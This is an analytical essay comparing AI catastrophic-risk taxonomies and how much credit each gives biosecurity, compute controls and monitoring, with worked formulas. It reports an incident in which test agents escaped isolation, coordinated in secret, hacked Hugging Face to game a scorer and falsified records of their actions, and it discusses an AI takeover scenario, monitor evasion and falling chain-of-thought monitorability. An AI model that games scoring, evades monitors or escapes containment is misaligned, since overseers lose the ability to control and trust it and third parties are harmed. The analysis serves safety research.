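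Developers could reduce what the design tool can do, and further downstream other people could reduce the likelihood or severity of a pandemic. Biosecurity counts as *named* because that second step is almost a definition of it, although Chin doesn't list respirators, DNA screening or any other particular defence, and a strict reader might want a specific proposal. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) also supported working at both ends, agreeing on the value of layered defences that include safeguards on AI models and the screening of DNA synthesis.

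For sudden loss of control, Chin uses *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. In one passage, a superintelligent AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. They quietly infect almost everyone, then kill most people when the AI triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill most of the survivors.

Clean air, protective equipment or early detection could interrupt the quiet spread of infection, and could also weaken the rogue AI's bioweapon threat in the overview by Hendrycks and colleagues. But Chin's measures for this risk mainly apply earlier in the chain of events. He recommends halting development when, for example, models approach dangerous levels of automated research. He therefore only implies a role for biosecurity, even though the event in his summary includes the creation of bioweapons.

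Chin explains that people who worry about this risk usually try to prevent superintelligence or to align it, and spend less time on concrete scenarios. That is a reasonable priority if nothing could stop a superintelligent AI once it had decided to attack. But if a defence could still limit the deaths, the pathway should include it. Chin's recommendations for the two biological attacks differ largely because one attacker is human and the other is a superintelligent AI.

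### Measures that follow an attribute

A measure can also gain breadth in Chin's paper without appearing in any pathway. He rates each risk on seven dimensions:

- intent: whether someone means to cause the harm
- competency: whether the AI does something unwanted well or fails at something wanted
- entity: whether the harm comes from people, AI or both
- polarity: whether one agent or several interacting agents cause it
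- linearity: whether the causes follow a direct chain or involve feedback and cascades
- reach: whether the harm stays with those involved or spills over to others
- order: whether it is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier effect.

Most ratings come with suggested measures, which apply to every risk with that rating. Capability evaluations, for instance, are suggested for harms that result from competent AI, so they apply to CBRN weapons, cyber offence and sudden loss of control, a breadth of 50%. They might also apply to gradual loss of control, which Chin rates "variable" for competency in his discussion but "competent" in his summary table. With the table's rating, their breadth rises to 67%.

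For monitoring, the result depends on how loosely one reads the suggestions.

| Rating | Suggested measure | Risk or risks added | Running breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Detect and disrupt malicious uses | CBRN; cyber offence | 33% |
| Caused by AI | Visibility into AI agents | Sudden loss of control | 50% |
| Multi-agent | Map interactions between agents | Gradual loss of control | 67% |
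| Second-order | A system for evaluating AI's real-world effects | Geopolitical risk | 83% |

The first two suggestions clearly involve continuing observation. Researchers could map how agents interact just once, and an evaluation could be a one-off test, so neither is clear enough to count. That leaves monitoring at 50%. Critch and Russell's proposal on interacting algorithms did count, because they explicitly asked for an institution to keep watching the algorithms.

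A more generous reading could raise the figure to 100%. Chin rates the entity as "variable" for four of the six risks, meaning that an AI might or might not cause the harm. If "visibility into AI agents" applied to all four, monitoring would be named for every risk. But that would include carbon emissions from data centres, and monitoring an AI agent doesn't make the electricity it uses any cleaner.

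The intentional-harm rating has a similar weakness. It reflects the attacker's intention, but how hard monitoring is in practice depends on the tool the attacker uses. Chin's biological pathway begins with the kind of tool that developers don't yet commonly monitor.

None of the seven dimensions concerns the means of harm, so none of the suggestions attached to them is biosecurity. Chin says that other useful dimensions may exist. If he had added one for means, with biological, digital, economic and other ratings, and had suggested pandemic defences for anything biological, biosecurity would have been named for both CBRN weapons and sudden loss of control. Its breadth would then have risen from 17% to 33%.

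Some of the ratings are also debatable. Chin defines an internalised harm as one mostly confined to people or organisations directly involved in the activity, and rates CBRN weapons that way. But a pandemic caused by a biological attack would mostly harm people who had nothing to do with the attack. Changing the rating to "externalised" would add algorithmic impact assessments and two other measures for spillover harms, even though the attack itself would be the same.

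### Compute controls

Chin doesn't propose compute controls for any of the six risks. The codes come from his text and tables, not from his flowcharts. He suggests halting development before AI becomes too dangerous, which could involve chips, but he doesn't explain how to enforce a halt. He also suggests governing AI as a dual-use technology when the harm is intentional. A reader who took this to mean export controls on chips could count compute controls as proposed for two of the six risks, CBRN weapons and cyber offence, which would give a breadth of 33%.

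Compute controls are clearly implied only in the environmental pathway, where demand for AI leads to more energy-intensive data centres that use carbon-intensive power. A government could interrupt that pathway by limiting how many data centres companies build or how much power they draw. Because the data centres are themselves the hazard, the case for controls here goes beyond the general argument that all AI runs on chips.

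That credits compute controls with protecting the climate but not with preventing an AI takeover, which is nearly the opposite of why most of their supporters want them. Responding to the same takeover scenario in *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) suggests that a treaty regulating the most advanced hardware is probably the least intrusive and most robust way to slow risky AI. He adds that some of the technology for securing hardware against attack would also help countries verify such a treaty. If Chin had included the treaty suggestion, compute controls would have been named as a measure against sudden loss of control.

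### A defence that works whoever attacks

If several attackers must all take the same step, blocking that step works against all of them. John Sotos, a doctor and retired US Air Force colonel whom Chin cites, developed this argument before *AI 2027* was published. His *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) distinguishes a central system, which has some degree of intelligence, from the peripheral systems through which it affects the world, such as nuclear weapons, biotechnology and even words.

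Sotos argues that an intelligence can do harm only through peripheral systems, the means by which it acts on the world. These systems can be deadly even when no intelligence directs them. Smallpox devastated the Aztecs, and an asteroid could end civilisation. He also argues that Stalin could kill a million people in two years because he controlled the Soviet security apparatus, and couldn't have done so from Switzerland. Sotos concludes that a robust approach "assumes the worst of the central system" and limits the damage that peripheral systems can do.

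He uses an equation to support this. Suppose N people or AI systems can each end civilisation, acting independently, and each has the same probability P of doing so in any year. The median lifetime of civilisation in years is then:

median lifetime = ln 0.5 / (N × ln(1 − P))

If 3,000 molecular biologists each have a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding per year, the median time until one of them succeeds is 231 years. Adding a superintelligent AI with the same chance shortens the median by only 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median is 23 years, and adding the AI shortens it by less than seven hours. A biological defence that halved everybody's chance of success would double the median in either case.

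The comparison depends heavily on the AI being no more dangerous than a biologist. Sotos also considers an AI with a 5% chance per year, equivalent to adding 50,000 biologists. In a world that began with 3,000, his equation gives a median of about 13 years. Halving everybody's chance would raise that to about 26 years, but preventing or aligning the AI would bring it back to 231, which reverses the priorities. Sotos answers that a world with 50,000 people capable of ending civilisation is both nearer and more probable than software that wants to kill everyone. He may be right, but this is a judgement about likelihoods that the equation can't settle.

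His broader point about shared steps holds without the equation. He describes Bostrom's plague scenario, in which a superintelligent AI designs a microbe and tricks people into making it. People with specialised software could follow the same route earlier, using their own staff and laboratories. Spending money to block that route would therefore be useful even if superintelligence never arrived.

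Late steps toward a harm are usually common to more pathways than early ones. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, finds that nearly every route to engineering a pandemic pathogen relies on synthetic DNA or RNA. Screening DNA orders could therefore affect nearly all attackers who engineer such a pathogen. It would not affect someone who grows an existing bacterium, like the perpetrator of the anthrax attack, or a leak from a laboratory freezer. Respirators and clean air could protect people in these cases too, because any airborne pathogen has to reach a victim's lungs.

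### An adversary with other routes

The argument assumes that attackers will keep trying to take the blocked step. A capable one might choose another. The benefit of a defence is then limited by how good the attacker's next-best route is:

reduction in risk = p₁ − max(p₁′, p₂)

Here p₁ is the attacker's chance of success by the best route, p₁′ is the chance by that same route after the defence, and p₂ is the chance by the next-best route. Suppose a defence cuts the chance that a biological attack succeeds from 60% to 20%. If the next-best route has a 10% chance of success, the risk falls by 40 percentage points. If it has a 50% chance, the attacker switches to it and the risk falls by only 10 points.

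Human attackers who can't use their first choice of weapon often have only a much less effective alternative. Sotos thinks only two existing threats, nuclear war and engineered plagues, would let one properly resourced person trigger a global catastrophe. He estimates that two people could do it with nuclear weapons. For biology, he points to about 180,000 people who wrote five or more scientific articles involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. This is a crude measure of who could make a deadly pathogen, but very few of those people would have a nuclear arsenal to use instead.

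Attackers might still switch to another kind of biological attack. Sotos warns that COVID-19 would have been much harder to control if it had spread through water, or had caused years of infection without symptoms, as HIV does. Respirators wouldn't stop a waterborne disease. "Biosecurity" covers both cases only because the word includes many defences, much as "monitoring" includes watching both people and AI systems.

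Superintelligent AI is the hard case, and published arguments about it have used the same scenario as Chin, the attack in *AI 2027*. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks better air, rapid testing and stronger immune systems could make that attack much less likely to succeed. People wouldn't need to defeat the attack completely, because a high chance of partial failure could deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose.

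He sets three conditions. The AI must not control the local authorities responsible for physical security, must not be able to hack every country's defences at once, and must not dominate information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. He thinks the first may or may not be met, depending on choices people make over the next few years, and argues that the other two are not hopeless. These conditions make biosecurity's value depend on politics, cybersecurity and public opinion. He admits that his arguments about biology don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life).

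Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that careful preparation could foil any particular strategy, such as bioweapons, and that a rival company with a friendly superintelligent AI could deploy the countermeasures quickly enough. But he expects power to be too concentrated by then for such a rival to exist. Even a friendly AI only six months behind might lose, because the stronger one could think of a strategy its opponents had missed or sabotage their defences. In the same discussion, Abram Demski argued that a misaligned superintelligent AI would probably choose a better method than any that people can predict.

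Demski's point counts against planning for only one scenario, but it doesn't make p₂ equal to p₁. Sotos had already answered a similar argument from Bostrom, arguing that a brilliant plan may need things that don't exist yet, such as seven billion doses of vaccine-resistant smallpox, and that people may be able to defeat the AI while it waits for them. *AI 2027* is mixed evidence. The AI chooses biology as its main weapon, which suggests the authors thought the other routes were worse, but it also has drones ready for any survivors.

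The sabotage objection is stronger against some defences than others. Demski pointed out that by the time of the attack, the best AI systems would be designing the defences, and could make poor ones or none. Tom Davidson replied that people could ask human experts to list promising defences and become suspicious if the AI had missed a good one. Kokotajlo doubted that enough people would agree on what the omission meant. The objection doesn't apply to respirators and air filters that governments buy before such systems exist. Kokotajlo agrees that slower AI development would leave more time to develop and deploy defences.

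The objection therefore weakens the case for biosecurity more in the sudden-loss pathway than in the CBRN pathway. The code *implied* does not account for what a clever attacker would do next. Monitoring has a similar problem. Chin compares a sudden takeover to the 1973 military coup in Chile and warns that an AI takeover could also involve covert planning with very few detectable signs.

### Pathways with no biological step

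Biosecurity measures have nothing to block in gradual loss of control. In Chin's pathway, which follows *Gradual Disempowerment*, AI becomes capable and widely used, people lose the jobs that supported them, and eventually they can't afford to meet their basic needs. He says upstream measures would be difficult because people want AI that is good at many tasks. Most of the work would therefore be downstream, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

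A respirator doesn't protect anyone from job loss, and monitoring AI systems wouldn't help much either, because people lose their jobs in plain view and there is no hidden plot to detect. Cyberattacks, carbon emissions and the war in Chin's geopolitical pathway also involve no biological step. Biosecurity therefore blocks a shared step in only two of the six pathways, however effective it is in those two.

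The fraction depends on how Chin divides the risks. He models only a biological attack for CBRN weapons. Splitting that category into chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would reduce biosecurity's breadth from 17% to 11% and its wider breadth from 33% to 22%. He could also have divided loss of control by the AI's method of attack, with separate pathways for an engineered pandemic, a famine and a nuclear exchange. The last two would not have counted toward biosecurity's breadth.

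### Other ways of tracing a pathway

A chart by Sotos gives a more extreme example of how much the division of risks affects how broad biosecurity looks. It shows 11 threats to civilisation, including asteroids, nuclear weapons, engineered plagues and killer robots, and five stages in the development of intelligence, from none at all to malevolent superintelligence. Biosecurity deals with one of the 11 threats, or 9%. But engineered plagues become possible in the third stage, when people have today's specialised software, and remain possible in the next two, so biosecurity is relevant to three of the five stages, or 60%.

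Chin took the term "risk pathway modeling" from *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025), which doesn't tie it to a fixed list of catastrophes. In that paper, a pathway leads from a source, such as an AI system's knowledge or abilities, through intermediate steps to the part of the world that is harmed. An analyst can start at either end. Working forward from a biological design tool, the analyst soon reaches the developer's safeguards. If the analyst starts instead with a city full of infected people and works backward, the first things to examine are the air, the hospitals and the speed of detection, whoever or whatever released the pathogen. Someone who works only forward could stop at the model and miss biosecurity altogether.

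At least one AI developer seems to have done something similar to Chin, in less detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines a framework that breaks biological and chemical weapons into planning, circumvention, materials and methods. It criticises the developer for modelling only one pathway to such weapons and for publishing no risk model for loss of control, for which the developer had said exact scenarios were speculative and hard to specify.

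So the difference between Chin's two biological attacks matters beyond his paper. When people describe a terrorist's steps in detail but leave an AI takeover vague, biosecurity looks like a measure only against terrorists. Readers can see the shared step only when both pathways are written out as far as the pathogen. Writing them out can also mislead, because a vivid scenario can make a guess about an AI's method look like knowledge.

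### The scores

A dagger marks the three codes that depend on the suggestions attached to Chin's seven dimensions. Counting only the pathways would change them to *implied*, because monitoring could interrupt an attacker's use of a model or an AI's preparations for an attack. Monitoring's breadth would then fall from 50% to zero, below biosecurity's, but monitoring's wider breadth would stay at 50%. The score for removing biological knowledge comes from Chin's proposal to reduce what biological design tools can do.

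| Measure | CBRN | Cyber offence | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control | Environmental | Geopolitical | Breadth | Wider breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Named | Absent | Implied | Absent | Absent | Absent | 17% | 33% |
| Compute controls | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Implied | Absent | 0% | 17% |
| Monitoring | Named† | Named† | Named† | Absent | Absent | Absent | 50% | 50% |
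| Removing biological knowledge (reported separately) | Named | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | 17% | not scored |

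## How do the four rankings compare, and why do they differ?

Monitoring scores highest in every scheme, whether or not the count includes categories that only imply a measure. No other part of the ranking stays the same across all schemes and both ways of counting. The table shows how many categories name or imply each measure. Developers have two rows because Google DeepMind's paper and the company policies use different categories.

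| Scheme | Categories | Biosecurity: named | Biosecurity: implied | Compute controls: named | Compute controls: implied | Monitoring: named | Monitoring: implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By cause | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| By accountability | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind's four areas | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
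| By pathway | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The rankings differ on whether compute controls or biosecurity comes second. If only named categories count, compute controls lead in the schemes based on cause and accountability, biosecurity leads in the company policies and the pathway scheme, and the two tie at zero in Google DeepMind's areas. Adding implied categories puts biosecurity ahead in the cause scheme, by 3 to 2, and doesn't change the order in the others. Most of these leads are a single category, which is close enough to treat as a tie. Biosecurity has a larger lead only in the company policies, where its named score depends on two vague commitments.

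Monitoring's lead is also weaker in some schemes than in others. If a strict reader rejected monitoring's disputed named codes, monitoring would tie with compute controls in the cause scheme and fall behind biosecurity in the pathway scheme. When implied categories count, rejecting the disputed codes would at worst leave monitoring tied for first.

Second place in the average of the five rows depends on which schemes are included. On named categories, biosecurity averages 14% and compute controls 13%. Without the company policies, biosecurity falls to 10% and compute controls rise to 17%.

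The rankings differ partly because their authors chose different examples and wrote for different readers. The boundaries between categories matter too, but their effect is hard to isolate in published schemes because the examples and readers also vary. Applying all four schemes to one real event keeps the facts constant.

### One break-in under four schemes

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps.) The agents ran commands on dozens of the company's servers and copied four private code repositories. The break-in was nowhere near a catastrophe, but OpenAI and outside investigators documented it in unusual detail.

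OpenAI tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and ran the agents in environments designed to isolate them from the internet. Agents in training had been leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service since May. By 8 July, agents under test had set up a new message board and reached the internet. They compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

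Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents soon found a way to produce the right answers without doing the work, but they believed the automated scorer would also check their method. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check the method, so the break-in didn't help them.

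Each of the four schemes offers at least one plausible label for this event.

| Scheme | Label | Reason for choosing it | Measures under that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| By cause | Organizational risk | Staff saw early signs, but the tests continued | Response plans, information security, red teaming |
| By cause | Rogue AI | Agents chased a passing score by means OpenAI never intended | An off-switch, research on control |
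| By accountability | Bigger than expected | OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved | Professional standards, AI that limits its own impact |
| By what a developer can address | Misalignment | Agents knew the attack was outside their task | Better training and oversight, monitoring, limits on access |
| By pathway | Cyber offence | The harm came through a cyberattack | Limits on the model's abilities, cyberdefence |

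### An accident or a rogue AI?

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on what the company had missed, which fits the organizational label. An internal team had noticed the message board and unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to a test but advised that there was no need to stop the test. Agents then overloaded the shared service until it failed. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, although the leaders of the response had not understood that agents were communicating through it.

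The same facts also fit the rogue AI label. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains the agents' behavior using the same boat-racing game that Hendrycks and colleagues use to illustrate rogue AIs. The agents also researched how to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. That resembles the deception Hendrycks and colleagues fear, but the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than their human supervisors. One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot".

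The evidence for the two labels comes from different sources. METR and OpenAI had agreed to exclude the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its response from the investigation. Outsiders have therefore examined the agents' behaviour, but most of what is known about the company's mistakes comes from the company. METR's evidence is also limited, because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they describe those AI readers as often unreliable.

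Both the organizational risks and rogue AIs labels can apply to the break-in. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reported OpenAI's conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security had. But if each event is counted in only one category, putting the break-in under organizational risks gives credit to information security and none to research on control, while putting it under rogue AIs does the opposite.

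### What did the company and its agents know?

Critch and Russell's decision tree starts from harm to a whole society, so the event doesn't strictly qualify, though a larger version would. The closest match is an impact bigger than expected, because OpenAI is a unified group and the main model was a research prototype that it had no plans to release. Critch and Russell's examples of that type include the "unexpected repurposing of a research prototype".

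However, the tree treats a company as having a single expectation. The staff who saw agents reach the internet in May had some reason to worry, while the leaders who restarted the tests in July apparently didn't see the danger. If a company counts as knowing whatever any employee knows, the label could move towards willful indifference, where the remedies are laws and audits. Critch and Russell's tree therefore has a problem similar to the one they found in Yampolskiy's taxonomy.

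The incident also complicates Critch and Russell's idea of making AI systems more cautious by telling each copy roughly how many others are running. At OpenAI, discovering the other agents made agents less cautious. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical but were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Awareness of other copies is therefore not enough to make agents cautious, though knowing the number might still help if it came from a human supervisor, an option that Critch and Russell mention.

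In Google DeepMind's scheme, whether the break-in was misalignment or a mistake depends on what the agents knew. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task, which would make the break-in a mistake. Based on METR's findings a month later, it was misalignment. The scheme names monitoring for misalignment but only weakly implies it for mistakes, so monitoring's code for this event improved when investigators read the agents' reasoning, although the event hadn't changed.

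The cyber pathway fits how the harm was done but not the motive. Chin suggests detecting malicious uses, but this would not have helped if the monitor checked only for malicious customers, because no person had asked for the attack. Sudden loss of control fits the motive better, but Chin's pathway for that risk begins with a superintelligent AI.

Even the word "intentional" has different meanings in different schemes. Slattery and colleagues define an intentional risk as an expected outcome of a person's or an AI system's pursuit of a goal. The break-in was probably intentional by that definition. Hendrycks and colleagues use the word in their overview to describe people who set out to cause harm, so the break-in was not intentional in their sense. Slattery and colleagues warn about this kind of confusion, where people use one name for different risks or different names for the same risk.

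OpenAI's response didn't follow any single label. The company's technical report sets out a four-part plan covering security, monitoring, alignment and incident response, and says such behaviour may "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". OpenAI also paused some training, which is the kind of measure Chin suggests for sudden loss of control. Biosecurity would not have helped under any of the labels.

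Monitoring would be useful under most of them. OpenAI says its current monitors, which check a model's written reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after learning what had happened. The alert on 27 June also shows that detection is only useful if somebody acts on it.

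### Five invented scenarios

The break-in shows that one event can fit several categories. The following example uses invented figures, so that every number is known, to show how category boundaries affect the scores. Suppose there are five possible catastrophes and at most one of them will happen. The last two columns give the share of each scenario's probability that a measure would remove.

| Scenario | Probability | Removed by biosecurity | Removed by monitoring |
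|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist pandemic | 2% | 40% | 10% |
| State bioweapon | 1% | 20% | 0% |
| Misaligned AI using a pathogen | 2% | 25% | 15% |
| Misaligned AI by other means | 3% | 0% | 15% |
| Gradual loss of control | 2% | 0% | 5% |

One author might group these scenarios by who causes the harm, putting the terrorist and the state under human actors, the two misaligned AIs under AI, and gradual loss of control under diffuse causes. Biosecurity would then help in two of the three categories.

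Another author might group the scenarios by weapon. Biological weapons would then include the terrorist, the state and the AI that use a pathogen. A misaligned AI that uses other means would be a second category, and gradual loss of control would be a third. Biosecurity would then help in only one of the three categories, whereas monitoring helps in all three under either grouping.

Only the scenario in which a misaligned AI uses a pathogen has moved. This cuts biosecurity's breadth from 67% to 33%, although the respirators work as well as before and every scenario is just as likely.

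### Adding up the risk removed

Adding up how much risk each measure removes avoids this problem:

risk removed = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ

Here p is the probability of a scenario and r is the fraction of that probability the measure removes. With probabilities in percentage points, the totals are:

biosecurity = (2 × 0.40) + (1 × 0.20) + (2 × 0.25) + (3 × 0) + (2 × 0) = 1.5 points

monitoring = (2 × 0.10) + (1 × 0) + (2 × 0.15) + (3 × 0.15) + (2 × 0.05) = 1.05 points

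Biosecurity would lower total risk from 10% to 8.5%, and monitoring would lower it to 8.95%. Monitoring has greater breadth under both groupings but removes less risk because it helps only a little in each category.

These totals stay the same however an author groups the scenarios. When two scenarios merge, their probabilities add up, and the fraction removed from the new category is an average weighted by probability:

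r = (p₁r₁ + p₂r₂) / (p₁ + p₂)

Multiplying that average by the new probability, p₁ + p₂, gives p₁r₁ + p₂r₂, which is what the two scenarios contributed separately. Splitting a category reverses the calculation, so it doesn't change the total either.

| Grouping | Category | Probability | Removed by biosecurity | Removed by monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By actor | Human | 3% | 1.0 points | 0.2 points |
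| By actor | AI | 5% | 0.5 points | 0.75 points |
| By actor | Diffuse | 2% | 0 points | 0.1 points |
| By weapon | Biological | 5% | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| By weapon | Other AI takeover | 3% | 0 points | 0.45 points |
| By weapon | Gradual | 2% | 0 points | 0.1 points |

A count lacks this protection because it records only whether a measure helps in each category. If a measure helps in two categories, merging them reduces both the number it covers and the total by one, which lowers its breadth unless that was already 100%. If it helps in only one of the two, the merged category still counts as covered and only the total falls, so its breadth rises.

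An author could even reverse the ranking this way. If each of the five scenarios is its own category, monitoring covers four categories and biosecurity covers three. But if the author splits the state bioweapon, the least likely scenario on the list, into bacteria, viruses and fungi, biosecurity covers five of the seven categories and monitoring still covers four.

Weighting each category by its probability doesn't solve the problem if the codes are still yes or no. Biosecurity helps in categories that hold 8 of the 10 points of risk when the risks are grouped by actor, but 5 when they are grouped by weapon. The first figure is higher because it counts the whole AI category, including takeover by other means, where biosecurity does nothing. The formula avoids this by also using the size of the effect.

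### Where the formula can mislead

For catastrophes that have never happened, the formula's inputs are guesses, and two experts could easily disagree by enough to change the ranking. If biosecurity removed 15% of the risk of a terrorist pandemic instead of 40%, its total would fall to 1.0 points, just below monitoring's.

The fraction removed must also account for attackers who switch to another route. If a misaligned AI that failed with a pathogen always succeeded by other means, the 0.5 points that biosecurity removes from the pathogen scenario would reappear in the scenario below it, and biosecurity's total would again be 1.0 points.

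The arithmetic also doesn't guarantee that people will estimate consistently. To match the figures above, someone asked about human attackers as a group would have to say that biosecurity removes a third of the risk. They might well give a different answer, because they would be thinking of terrorists and forgetting about states. Regrouping leaves the total unchanged only when the estimates for the new categories are calculated from the estimates for the old ones.

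Overlapping categories cause double counting. If a scheme listed the misaligned AI with a pathogen under both "biological attacks" and "AI takeover", biosecurity's total would rise to 2.0 points and monitoring's to 1.35, although neither measure would be more useful. This matters in practice because Slattery and colleagues observed that many taxonomies are designed to be comprehensive and let risks span several categories. Anyone applying the formula to such a taxonomy would first have to rewrite its categories as scenarios that can't happen together.

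That may be impossible for some risks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the catastrophic risks they list are not "one-shot" and could arise at different stages of AI development, including long after the first AGI. For example, people who avoid a pandemic in one decade may face a gradual loss of control in the next. An estimate over a long period would have to include the later risks that people survive to face when a measure succeeds.

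The totals for different measures can't be added together either. Biosecurity and monitoring both reduce the risk of a terrorist pandemic, but monitoring can't prevent an attack that biosecurity has already prevented. If the two work independently, together they remove about 2.4 points of risk in the example, rather than the 2.55 that adding their totals would give.

### When probabilities are unknown

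Counting is easier to defend when nobody can supply credible probabilities. It is also a special case of the formula. Suppose all K categories are equally likely and have a total probability P. If a measure removes the same fraction r of the risk in each of the N categories it covers, then:

risk removed = P × r × N / K

The last part, N / K, is the measure's breadth. A count therefore ranks measures correctly if the categories are about equally likely and every measure is about equally effective wherever it helps. Someone who has no idea how likely the categories are or how effective the measures are may have no better method than counting.

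The five routes to catastrophe that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe give some support to this approach, since they say their argument requires readers to accept only some of the routes. A government that doesn't know which threats are real may care most about having some defence against each, and a count shows where it has none. Similarly, Hendrycks and colleagues wanted their overview to ask "what could go wrong?" before anything did, and they included catastrophes that they considered less likely than others.

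Counts are also easier to check, because a critic can look up whether a text recommends DNA screening but not whether screening would prevent 40% of terrorist pandemics. People who already favour a measure can choose probabilities that put it first, and an exact figure such as 1.5 points may make the guesses behind it look more scientific than they are.

But counting still involves guesses about probability. In the example, gradual loss of control makes up a third of all risk if the three categories by actor get equal weight, but a fifth if the five scenarios do. A count treats categories as probability estimates, although authors who chose them for clarity probably didn't intend that.

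In all five rows of the combined table, monitoring covers every category that biosecurity covers, so it covers at least as much of the risk whatever probabilities someone gives to the categories. Monitoring doesn't cover everything that compute controls do, because the pathway scheme implies compute controls, but not monitoring, for environmental risk.

If one measure covers every category that another covers, this stays true when categories are merged but may not when they are split. In the example, monitoring covers every category that biosecurity covers when the scenarios are grouped by actor. When the state bioweapon and the terrorist pandemic are separated, only biosecurity helps with one of them. Measures that cover the same categories can also differ in effect, since biosecurity removes three times as much of the biological risk as monitoring does.

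A funder can sometimes use the formula without knowing every probability, by working out where the ranking would change. With the other invented figures fixed, monitoring ranks below biosecurity until the chance of a misaligned AI taking over by other means reaches 6%, at which point the two tie. A funder who can't put a number on that risk might still be able to say whether it is above or below 6%.

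## Do measures that look robust on paper work in practice?

Nobody can directly measure how much a safety measure would reduce the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. The evidence covers narrower questions, such as how much of a model's reasoning its developer can read or how many DNA suppliers check their orders.

Unlike a specialised measure, a broad one that protects against several threats in the same way can also lose all of that protection to a single flaw. Suppose a measure has an 80% chance of working against each of two threats. If those chances are independent, there is a 4% chance that it fails against both. If both depend on the same piece of technology, that chance rises to 20%. The average effect is the same, but the measure is worse insurance in the second case.

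### Monitoring users

A developer can count the malicious users it catches but not the ones it misses, so it can't calculate a detection rate from its own records. It can ask testers to pose as malicious users, but the result depends on how well they imitate real ones.

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 conversations in a million are dangerous, and a classifier flags 99% of those and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 10 dangerous conversations and 1,000 harmless ones, so roughly one alert in 100 would be real, and somebody would have to read every alert to find the real ones.

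A monitor has many chances to catch a careless user. If it has a 10% chance of flagging each suspicious message, and detections are independent, it has a 96% chance of flagging at least one message out of 30. Detections are no longer independent when the monitor is watching an AI system that understands how it works. Whatever kept the first message from being flagged would probably work for the other 29 too, so the chance of detection could stay near 10%. A taxonomy that lists monitoring under both misuse and misalignment gives it equal credit for both, even though it protects much less against such a system than against careless users.

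### Monitoring AI systems

Developers monitor an AI system partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. In a 2025 paper, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, several colleagues and other co-authors called this method valuable but "fragile", Gizmodo reported.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which reports a "substantial" decrease in monitorability across most lengths of output. In tests, Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI told it to.

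OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. The number of flags depends on two things:

flags = misaligned acts × share of those acts that the monitor catches

Astra could trigger half as many flags as Sol either because it misbehaves half as often or because the monitor catches half as much of its misbehaviour. OpenAI's other alignment tests support the first explanation. But as a model becomes harder to monitor, a drop in flags becomes weaker evidence that it is behaving well.

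OpenAI regards alignment as its main protection against misaligned behaviour and monitoring as an additional layer. With this release, it nevertheless extended misalignment monitoring to all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, which takes significant computing power. One of the main methods behind that monitoring became less reliable at the same time.

The weakness could spread to other companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design in which a model passes its work through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying and extending the design until people can't follow a model's reasoning at all. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable.

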